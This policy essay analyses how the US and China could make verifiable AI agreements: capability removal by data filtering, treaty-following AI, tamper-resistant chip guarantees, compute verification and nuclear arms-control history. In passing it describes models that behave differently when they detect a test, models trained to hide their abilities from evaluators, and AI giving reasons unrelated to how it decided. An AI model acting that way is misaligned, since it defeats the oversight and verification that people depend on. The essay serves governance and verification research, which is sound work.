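Developers can try to keep an ability out of a model by removing the relevant material from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this with material related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), one filtered model was ten times more robust than models with the best safeguards added after training.

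Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and *DETER* (2026) reports that this worked better in larger models. The paper also describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that developers can later delete. But fine-tuning can quickly reverse some attempts to suppress an ability.

This research is encouraging for a company that wants to publish a model without helping terrorists. A promise between states is much harder to secure, because the country making it has the original data and enough chips to train a new model from scratch, which resistance to fine-tuning doesn't prevent.

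It is also unclear what developers would have to remove. Biological weapons are a fairly narrow subject, but the abilities that could bring dominance may come from general skill at science and engineering. An AI with no knowledge of missile defence could still invent a sensor that makes it possible. If developers removed everything that might contribute to a weapon, they would lose much of the research that makes advanced AI worth building.

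A guarantee must also last through every later generation of AI. In principle, each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing it on intact, the guarantee would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations, which might not take long in an intelligence explosion. A system that enforced the guarantee reliably would create a different danger, because it would resist some of the changes developers need to be able to make if they discover something wrong with an AI's goals.

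### AI that refuses to break a treaty

The United States could instead build AI that has dangerous abilities but won't use them against other countries. A developer could write respect for sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) develops a similar idea, in which a government's AI agents follow its orders unless doing so would violate a particular treaty.

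Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and interpret them. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach them, and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. Because the agent could read a very long treaty, negotiators could write detailed rules for individual military bases or undersea cables.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that without such limits, AI would make governments harder to trust. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty on its own initiative, and other countries would struggle to tell whether the government had ordered it to. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell journalists about them, but this kind of AI would probably do neither.

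AI has become fairly good at legal argument. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in an international law competition for students. The submissions received average to superior marks, though the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the writing. Maas and Olasunkanmi still considered the agents of the time too unreliable for this job. They also worried that an agent might favour its own government's reading of the treaty, or give legal reasons unrelated to how it reached its decision.

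Two governments might accept an agent whose reasoning they didn't fully understand if it gave answers they agreed with in thousands of test cases. But some models behave differently when they detect a test. Even if the agent were reliable, each government would need to know that the other was still using it. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can remove its refusals cheaply. The government that made the promise would have that access, and could also give the forbidden work to another model.

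### Chips that enforce the rules

Limits built into the hardware would be harder for a government to remove. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose fitting AI chips with a small processor that can check or restrict what the chips do, inside a casing that resists tampering. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

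*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two ways chips could support an agreement between countries. The chips could prove to other countries that their owners were following the agreement. Or they could block forbidden work and accept new rules only with digital signatures from all the main powers. Under the second option, a newly elected president who wanted to break the agreement would inherit chips that still enforced it. The country could start making ordinary chips again, but this would take time, and its rivals could respond.

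China would not trust a secret American design, and it has some reason for suspicion. People have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The two countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could make its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%, which they think is acceptable.

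The rules would have to change as AI improved, and every method for changing them gives one or more states power over the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules could expire after about three months, so everyone had to install the next one. But if all the approving states had to sign the next set, any of them could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing. If two of three states could extend the old rules, they could threaten the third. If one state could extend them alone, it might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep some of its own chips on the old rules.

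Another possibility is to allow changes only if they make the rules less strict. This would protect users from a government that wanted to abuse the system. But it would also prevent states from tightening the rules if a type of AI that had seemed safe turned out to be dangerous.

The worst failure would be for one state to secretly find a way to free its own chips, then refuse to sign any change that would help the others catch up. The agreement would then hold back everyone except the cheat, and could produce the dominance it was meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement in which chips only provide proof of compliance would probably be more stable, because countries could leave it as soon as they caught someone cheating.

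In one model of such agreements, whether a state gains by cheating depends on how quickly its rivals respond. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning a renewed race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. If rivals respond quickly, the first state to cheat might have a 55% chance of winning, which makes cheating worth about 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. If rivals need months to unlock their chips and the cheater's chance of winning rises to 90%, cheating is worth 1.35. The state would then keep the agreement only if it saw at least a 26% chance that a new race would end in disaster for everyone.

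Patell and Guest apply the idea of built-in limits to weapons as well. A missile defence system might fire only after an enemy attack, or a missile might switch itself off when it crossed a certain border. Both would need protection from tampering, but the missile's check is simpler because it depends only on location. The defence system would have to distinguish real attacks from ones its owner faked, and detect attacks its enemy tried to hide. These limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the country's weapons and the country wasn't secretly building others without them.

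### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest expect partial reassurance to be enough to prevent an attack, because a real rival would have doubts. It might doubt that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was close to it, or that the United States would abuse it. The promise also might not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up.

Suppose a rival gives each of these three things a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. It then sees a 12.5% chance of being dominated. If it would sabotage American AI at anything above 10%, the United States can prevent the sabotage by lowering the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 50% to 40%. New laws and a few well-chosen appointments might be enough.

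Reassuring the rival becomes much harder as AI advances. If its first two estimates rise to 90% each, it will hold back only if it puts the chance of abuse at about 12% or less. Promises that once reassured the rival could stop doing so even if the United States kept them all. A rival that would attack only if the combined probability exceeded 50%, perhaps because it feared nuclear retaliation, would tolerate a chance of abuse of up to about 62%, even with both estimates at 90%.

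New evidence could also make the rival less worried, for example by showing that AI had little effect on nuclear deterrence. A rival that expects to learn more while it can still attack has a reason to wait, but one that expects to lose that ability first has to decide based on what it believes now. Reassurance is therefore most useful while the rival can still attack and its uncertainty still gives it some reason to wait.

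The United States could make pledges and appoint cautious officials within months, but these measures would mean less as its power grew. Chip-level guarantees and AI that reliably refuses would hold up better, but they need years of work or research breakthroughs, and under the forecasts of November 2026 there may be only a year or two.

Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures together might be convincing. The combination works best if different people or countries control the measures, because a single government with a decisive advantage could repeal its own laws, retrain its AI and take back its chips in the same week.

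A weaker state may therefore prefer to limit how far the leader gets ahead. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to offer a "sovereignty guarantee", under which they keep advancing but promise not to threaten anyone's independence. But a treaty can ban only the weapons that negotiators foresee. By the time an unexpected one appeared, the weaker state might have too little power left to object. It has more bargaining power at the start, which it could use to demand a cap on compute or a veto over the largest training runs. The leader would be giving up much more than under a sovereignty guarantee, and would agree only if it took the threat of an attack seriously.

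## Checking an agreement before time runs out

A state that won a cap on its rival's compute would still need verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. Breakout time is how long a state that breaks the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. If the other parties take longer than that to notice and respond, they will be too late even with perfect evidence.

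### Known data centres and hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must establish both that the large AI projects a state declares obey the rules and that the state has no undeclared ones. Most of the paper's methods could miss much smaller projects, because it deals with those that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

A state could cheat at a known data centre by lying about what the chips had done, by declaring a forbidden project and hoping nobody noticed the breach, or by declaring one project truthfully and running an undeclared one in the spare hours. It could also build a data centre in secret.

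A careful cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. The chance of catching the cheat is then about 30%, and better checks on declarations won't raise it. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to arm in secret, cheating was worthwhile if the chance of detection was below about 43%, so a 30% chance would not deter that state.

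### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an early survey, recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or their parts. Only three, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

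Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a state has registered ten million chips and secretly moved 1% of them, or 100,000, somewhere else. If inspectors asked to see 300 registered chips chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Chips that companies sold before the register existed are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is still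 worryingly high.

They consider tracking new chips feasible for now, because nobody could build a secret factory that could make the best ones. But they don't examine how the United States and China would convince each other that their tracking was honest. Western sales records wouldn't cover chips from Chinese factories, so Beijing would have to let inspectors in.

### Looking for hidden buildings

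A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts of electricity. It needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that detects data centres in satellite pictures. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can reveal largely on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better.

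Electricity records can help investigators identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Investigators would also need the power company's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

Size also matters less if developers can split a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. A state could therefore spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites. This would take more staff and suppliers but fewer large cooling towers, and each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

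A state could also try to conceal large clusters without splitting them up. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put them underwater, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so someone at one of those companies might reveal the project. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its chips, nobody can rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though facilities at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

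### What the known chips are doing

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removes any, but neither method shows what the chips are computing.

Inspectors can check the work a state declares by repeating some of it. The state provides its code, its data and the resulting model under conditions that prevent its rival from copying them. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on trusted chips and check whether the results are nearly the same. This can show that the declared work happened, but a state could fake some results, so inspectors would need other tests too.

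Inspectors would also have to rule out an undeclared project on the same chips. Power meters could help them estimate how much work the chips had done in total, and the declared projects should account for nearly all of it. But the estimate would be imprecise. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work of two million chips, the remaining 5% would equal the output of a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips.

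Network devices could give inspectors more detail by recording samples of the data that chips exchange. Inspectors could then compare these samples with the declared work. Baker and colleagues note that engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but that the most thorough ones would need new designs for the equipment next to the chips. The state under inspection would also need to know that nobody was using the devices to spy on it or planning to use them to sabotage its data centre.

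Security features inside the chips could provide the most complete record, by signing a log of the code and data used to produce each model. But they are also the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student using a laptop broke an Intel security chip with a high official security rating. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

A cruder option is to limit communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, fast connections within a group of 128 chips and very slow connections to everything outside it. The group could still answer users' questions but contribute little to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the company's code.

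### People who know

Large AI projects employ many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. With ten people, it would be about 10%.

The calculation overstates how reliable whistleblowing would be, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that asking for one wouldn't look suspicious. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for contradictions in their answers. None of this needs new technology, but nobody can say in advance how well it would work.

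Relying on staff to report violations would probably work less well as AI took over research. A company with thousands of automated researchers might need only a few people who understood what it was building, though data centres would still need construction and maintenance workers. Developers could train the AI researchers to report violations, but a cheating government could order the developers to remove that training.

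A state can use spies to check an agreement without the other state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. But other governments may find it hard to check claims made by a rival's spies. This matters because suspicion of a hidden programme can itself prompt an attack.

### How much openness is safe?

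A state may refuse inspection even if it has nothing to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman focus on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they help an enemy attack or overtake it, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Suppose an agreement is worth 20 more to a state than a race, and its rival will sign only if inspectors would catch cheating at least half the time. Both sides can still gain if inspections that thorough would expose secrets worth 10 to the state, but if the secrets are worth 30, the state will refuse to sign, even if it intended to comply.

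Some facts are safer to reveal than others. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this helped with targeting, and states may similarly tolerate revealing where their data centres are. The contents of a leading AI model are far more sensitive because a rival that copied them would have the model. An inspection that exposed them could therefore cause the shift in power that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

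Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think technology could ease this trade-off. While a data centre ran, its hardware would produce short codes that could later be used to check its data but would not reveal it. The state would later bring the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Software there would confirm that the data matched the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

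The rival could keep its test questions secret too, so the state couldn't prepare a model just to pass them. Both governments could examine the software in advance to make sure it released only the test results, whereas human inspectors remember whatever they see.

Simpler checks already exist. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data from several organisations. The trial used confidential computing, chip features that let people use data without seeing it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. The United States and China would need it most, but Harack warns against relying on it if either state tries hard to break it.

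### When civilian and military AI look alike

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are closely connected and hard to tell apart. An inspector can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But the AI that runs supply chains might also run military logistics, so checking what it does could expose both industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

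Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. Krawec (2026) is more hopeful and examines what AI inspectors could learn from the agency's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to further blur the line between civilian and military technology. For instance, a self-steering cargo ship could become a warship without the crew quarters that might have identified it as one.

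Governments can sometimes make military and civilian technology easy to tell apart again. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched space rockets and long-range missiles from similar sites. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while civilian rockets stayed above ground. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI similarly easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Its members might put digital marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware or require them to give reasons that people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI.

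Companies might join the cartel to keep their access to government customers. American chemical companies supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. But the cartel would mainly help people recognise AI in weapons, and a general-purpose superintelligence in a civilian laboratory could be dangerous without a military mark.

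Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel would fail if a cheat could keep an advantage secret for long, or if the first state to reach AGI could use a huge advantage to eliminate its rivals. They assume that neither is likely and that AGI will arrive in the early to mid-2030s. Governments that expect a decisive advantage within two years fear the situation in which the cartel would fail.

A limit on all large training runs would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would only have to measure a run's size, whatever its purpose. But the limit would also stop valuable civilian work.

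### The time a cheat needs

Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would take them about 290 days. If better algorithms gave the same result with a tenth of the operations, the run would take about 29 days.

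The table extends the calculation to smaller clusters and to the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁶, after a tenfold gain in algorithms | 10²⁴ operations | Outward signs if the state doesn't disguise the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 7 hours | Very large power and cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 290 days | 3 days | Cooling equipment that satellites can usually reveal |
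| 1,000 | 79 years | 8 years | 29 days | Similar to a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 790 years | 79 years | 290 days | Almost none |

A low limit on training prevents a larger number of dangerous projects but is easier to break in secret. A state could break MIRI's limit in a month with 1,000 chips, which satellites probably wouldn't reveal. MIRI's draft agreement would have to rely on chip tracking, which is why it covers clusters as small as 16 H100s.

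Suppose that an intelligence agency needs three months to notice the site with 100,000 chips. Governments then need two months to confirm the evidence and agree on what to do, and another month to act. This might be optimistic, because if the evidence is unclear, they may want to ask for an explanation, investigate and demand a temporary shutdown before they impose penalties, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If the whole process does take six months, they can stop a run that needs 290 days, but a run that needs only 29 days will finish two months before the agency notices the site.

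The margin disappears long before algorithms become ten times better. Six months is too slow once the number of operations needed drops by 38%. That drop takes about five months if the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and less than three months if AI doubles the pace of improvement.

These figures count time from the start of training. Building the site and collecting 100,000 chips could take much longer, and the agency might notice during that period. The state would also need time to turn its new model into weapons or wealth, so the end of training isn't necessarily the last chance to respond.

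A state could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. With a million declared chips, it could then perform 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. Its rivals would know at once, but they would have only those 29 days to respond. Gathering chips into a few monitored places makes cheating easier to detect, but it helps other states respond only if they or the inspectors can still cut the power.

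### When the breakthrough is software

A software-driven intelligence explosion is the hardest to detect because it needs no new buildings or chips. Thousands of AI systems doing research in a declared data centre would mostly run existing models and small experiments, so they might never break a limit on large training runs.

The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose wouldn't necessarily stop AI models from doing AI research, either, because a group of chips that can run models to answer customers' questions can also run models that read papers and write code. Inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing, which again raises the problem of protecting secrets.

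Success would also make later cheating easier. If the AI researchers found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the state could move the next stage to a much smaller hidden site. The inspectors might still be using a limit based on the old method. As AI replaced human researchers, fewer people would know enough to report the cheating.

Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep a given AI capability out of reach forever, but they think it could give states time to study new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States that needed more time could limit chip production or expensive experiments with new algorithms, although cheap experiments would still be hard to detect.

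### What should the limit measure?

A limit on compute is attractive because inspectors can check it from physical evidence. They can count chips and measure power use even if the state won't show them its models. But negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

Limits on test scores would more directly address what states fear. An agreement might, for instance, forbid any model that could carry out AI research without human help. But inspectors would have to know that they were testing the state's best model, and the state might train that model to hide its abilities so that it scored low. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

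The limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 would instead use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester finds the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then divides 1 by that mean. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, so the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity.

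Testers could calculate perplexity from secret texts in a neutral data centre and release a single number.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

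A developer could manipulate a model's perplexity by making the model less confident. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a 50% chance each time, for a perplexity of 2. If the developer lowers that chance to 40% but keeps the correct word the most likely choice, the perplexity rises to 2.5, although a user who always takes the most likely word sees no difference.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is probably more serious for an agreement between states. Perplexity misses gains from this kind of post-training, so each state might see the other's figure hold steady while the other's real power grew. That could be worse than having no figure, because it would reassure governments when they ought to be worried.

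Combining limits on chips and compute with regular tests looks more practical. With the limits in place, inspectors would know where dangerous work could happen. Any project above a certain size would then have to pass several tests at regular intervals, including one for perplexity. Inspectors would still miss a small project that made a major discovery, and negotiators would have to revise the limits often. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to others, but they note that inspectors need much the same equipment for most of them.

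### What could start first

Physical inspections could start at once, according to Scher and Thiergart. Within months, governments could begin registering chips, install cameras and set up protected channels for whistleblowers. Confidential computing is ready for tests of ordinary commercial models. None of these would make either side fully confident about what a secretive government was doing, but they would make cheating harder while engineers worked on better methods.

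Estimates of how long network devices would take vary. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart expected engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. The longer estimate seems safer for an agreement between rivals, since each would want its own experts to take the devices apart. A thorough system might also need millions of devices.

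New security features inside chips would take several years to design and deploy in enough data centres. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises in which experts try to defeat the verification system. These could begin now, and it would be better to find weaknesses before a treaty depends on the system.

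If the forecasts of November 2026 are right, an agreement would have to start with the checking methods that are ready first. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors might need to spend long periods inside the most sensitive data centres. States that couldn't accept this would need a blunter rule, such as switching off some of their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable fallback, because checking that a data centre has no power is much easier than checking what it is computing.

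A shutdown would be expensive, so governments would want to end it as soon as they had a better way to check each other. They could start building network devices and a neutral data centre before agreeing on any limits, since almost any agreement would need them.

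## How states acted when they expected earlier shifts in power

After the Second World War, the United States also tried to negotiate controls before a rival caught up. It alone had the atomic bomb, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. In the early 1960s, American leaders worried about a Chinese bomb. By 1986, Soviet leaders were worried about American work on a defense against their missiles. For all three cases, historians can now compare what leaders said in public with what they wrote in secret.

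### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

American experts disagreed widely about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, said in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one that August, helped by spies who had passed on the American design. Bush and Conant were off by about a year, and the CIA by about four.

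In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. Once the system was running and penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country would be able to use its UN veto to protect a violator.

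Baruch based his plan on an earlier report by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group didn't think inspection alone would work. If the authority were the only body allowed to run dangerous plants, any such plant run by a country would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

Baruch also estimated the breakout time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant belonging to the authority might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He used this estimate to argue that there would be no time to debate a punishment. The estimate also exposed a weakness in the plan, because the authority would build such plants around the world.

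Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so Moscow would reveal secrets while Washington still had its bombs and could abandon the process. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up those bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

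Stalin could also end the American nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb. If building one would take about four years, Baruch's plan was worth accepting only if it would disarm the United States sooner, but Baruch gave no dates for its stages.

The Soviet position on inspection softened in late 1946. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. But he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko was later certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope too, and that both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

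The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947. Baruch had fought hardest over the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war, which could happen with or without a vote.

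Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the same deadline justified threatening war. Between 1945 and 1948 Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of the bomb while only the West had it, and should be ready to fight if it refused. After a speech in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted war at once, which he denied. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a communist invention, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said it was entirely true.

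Russell's policy accepted a risk of the war he hoped to avoid. His defenders say that he recommended a threat, not an attack, and expected Stalin to give in, which is a fair description of what he hoped for. But he conceded in the interview that a government can't make such a threat unless it is prepared to have its bluff called.

The United States had practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union while only it had atomic bombs. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and a little over 100 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops might also have overrun Western Europe, from which the United States had withdrawn most of its army. The American monopoly was therefore far from a decisive strategic advantage. Many officials also wrongly expected it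 to last for years more, which may have helped to keep the peace.

Calls for war continued after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech, and Truman told the country that he did not believe in preventive war.

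### China's bomb, 1960–1964

President Kennedy was alarmed about China before anyone had carefully studied what a Chinese bomb would change. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), one adviser recalls that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. That July, intelligence analysts said a test could come in early 1964 but was more likely later that year or in 1965. Kennedy had roughly as much warning as forecasters gave of automated AI research in November 2026.

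In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban. These included sabotage or invasion by forces from Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, a naval blockade, air strikes on nuclear sites and the use of a small nuclear weapon.

General Curtis LeMay, acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought open military force was unrealistic. China might sign an agreement under pressure and then break it, and an attack by the United States alone could escalate. He thought China might give in quickly if Moscow cooperated.

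Kennedy therefore turned to the Soviet Union. He considered giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, but his secretary of state objected. In July his envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow, instructed to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said having the bomb would make China more restrained. He would also have found it very hard to justify plotting with Washington against another communist state. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes how the head of the US arms control agency spoke of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing.

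Taiwan was more willing, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. He wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, produced the most careful analysis. He concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could strike China, which could not strike the United States, so he thought its leaders would probably use the bomb to deter attacks and gain prestige. In a second study, finished in April 1964, he thought a military strike might delay China's nuclear program by four or five years. But it could miss unknown sites and provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases, and China would probably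 rebuild underground.

Johnson was right to worry about the targets. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but American analysts had assumed that it would use plutonium and believed that China had a plutonium reactor at Baotou. Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

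On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen unless the United States and China were already fighting. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again, without success. In August the CIA had predicted that China would not test before 1965. On 15 October the agency's scientists said a test would come within six to eight months, and China tested the next day.

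The decision depended more on what a Chinese bomb would mean than on when China would have one. Burr and Richelson also give weight to the coming election and to the president's wish to avoid war with China over Vietnam. They can't say whether Kennedy would have decided differently. China did not become the reckless power Kennedy had feared, but restraint had a downside that Robert Johnson had foreseen. The Chinese bomb gave India a reason to develop its own, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

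There was hardly any sign of an offer to China, although bargaining theory suggests there should have been one. The Joint Chiefs mentioned trade, food aid and membership of international organisations as possible incentives, but the negotiations that Burr and Richelson describe were with Moscow and Taipei, about how to stop Beijing.

### A shield against missiles

A country that could block most incoming missiles might think it could attack first and survive the retaliation. To avoid a race to build such defences, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. The treaty let each country defend two sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. It also banned developing and testing space-based defences.

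This was the kind of bargain over future power that Chadefaux describes. Neither country had a working national defence to give up, and both expected a race to be expensive. Each could also check on the other by satellite, because a national defence needed enormous radars that took years to build.

States did not always respond quickly when they detected a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Five years later the Reagan administration declared that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty but did not call the radar a "material breach", according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The United States could tolerate the delay because one radar could not protect the Soviet Union from missiles.

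In 1983 President Reagan also launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a much more ambitious shield. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told colleagues in 1986 that a new arms race would be beyond their strength and they would lose it. Records in Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* show that Soviet experts thought their country was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences. They did not expect anyone to deploy a full system until after 2010, so Gorbachev was worried about the cost of competing long before a shield could work.

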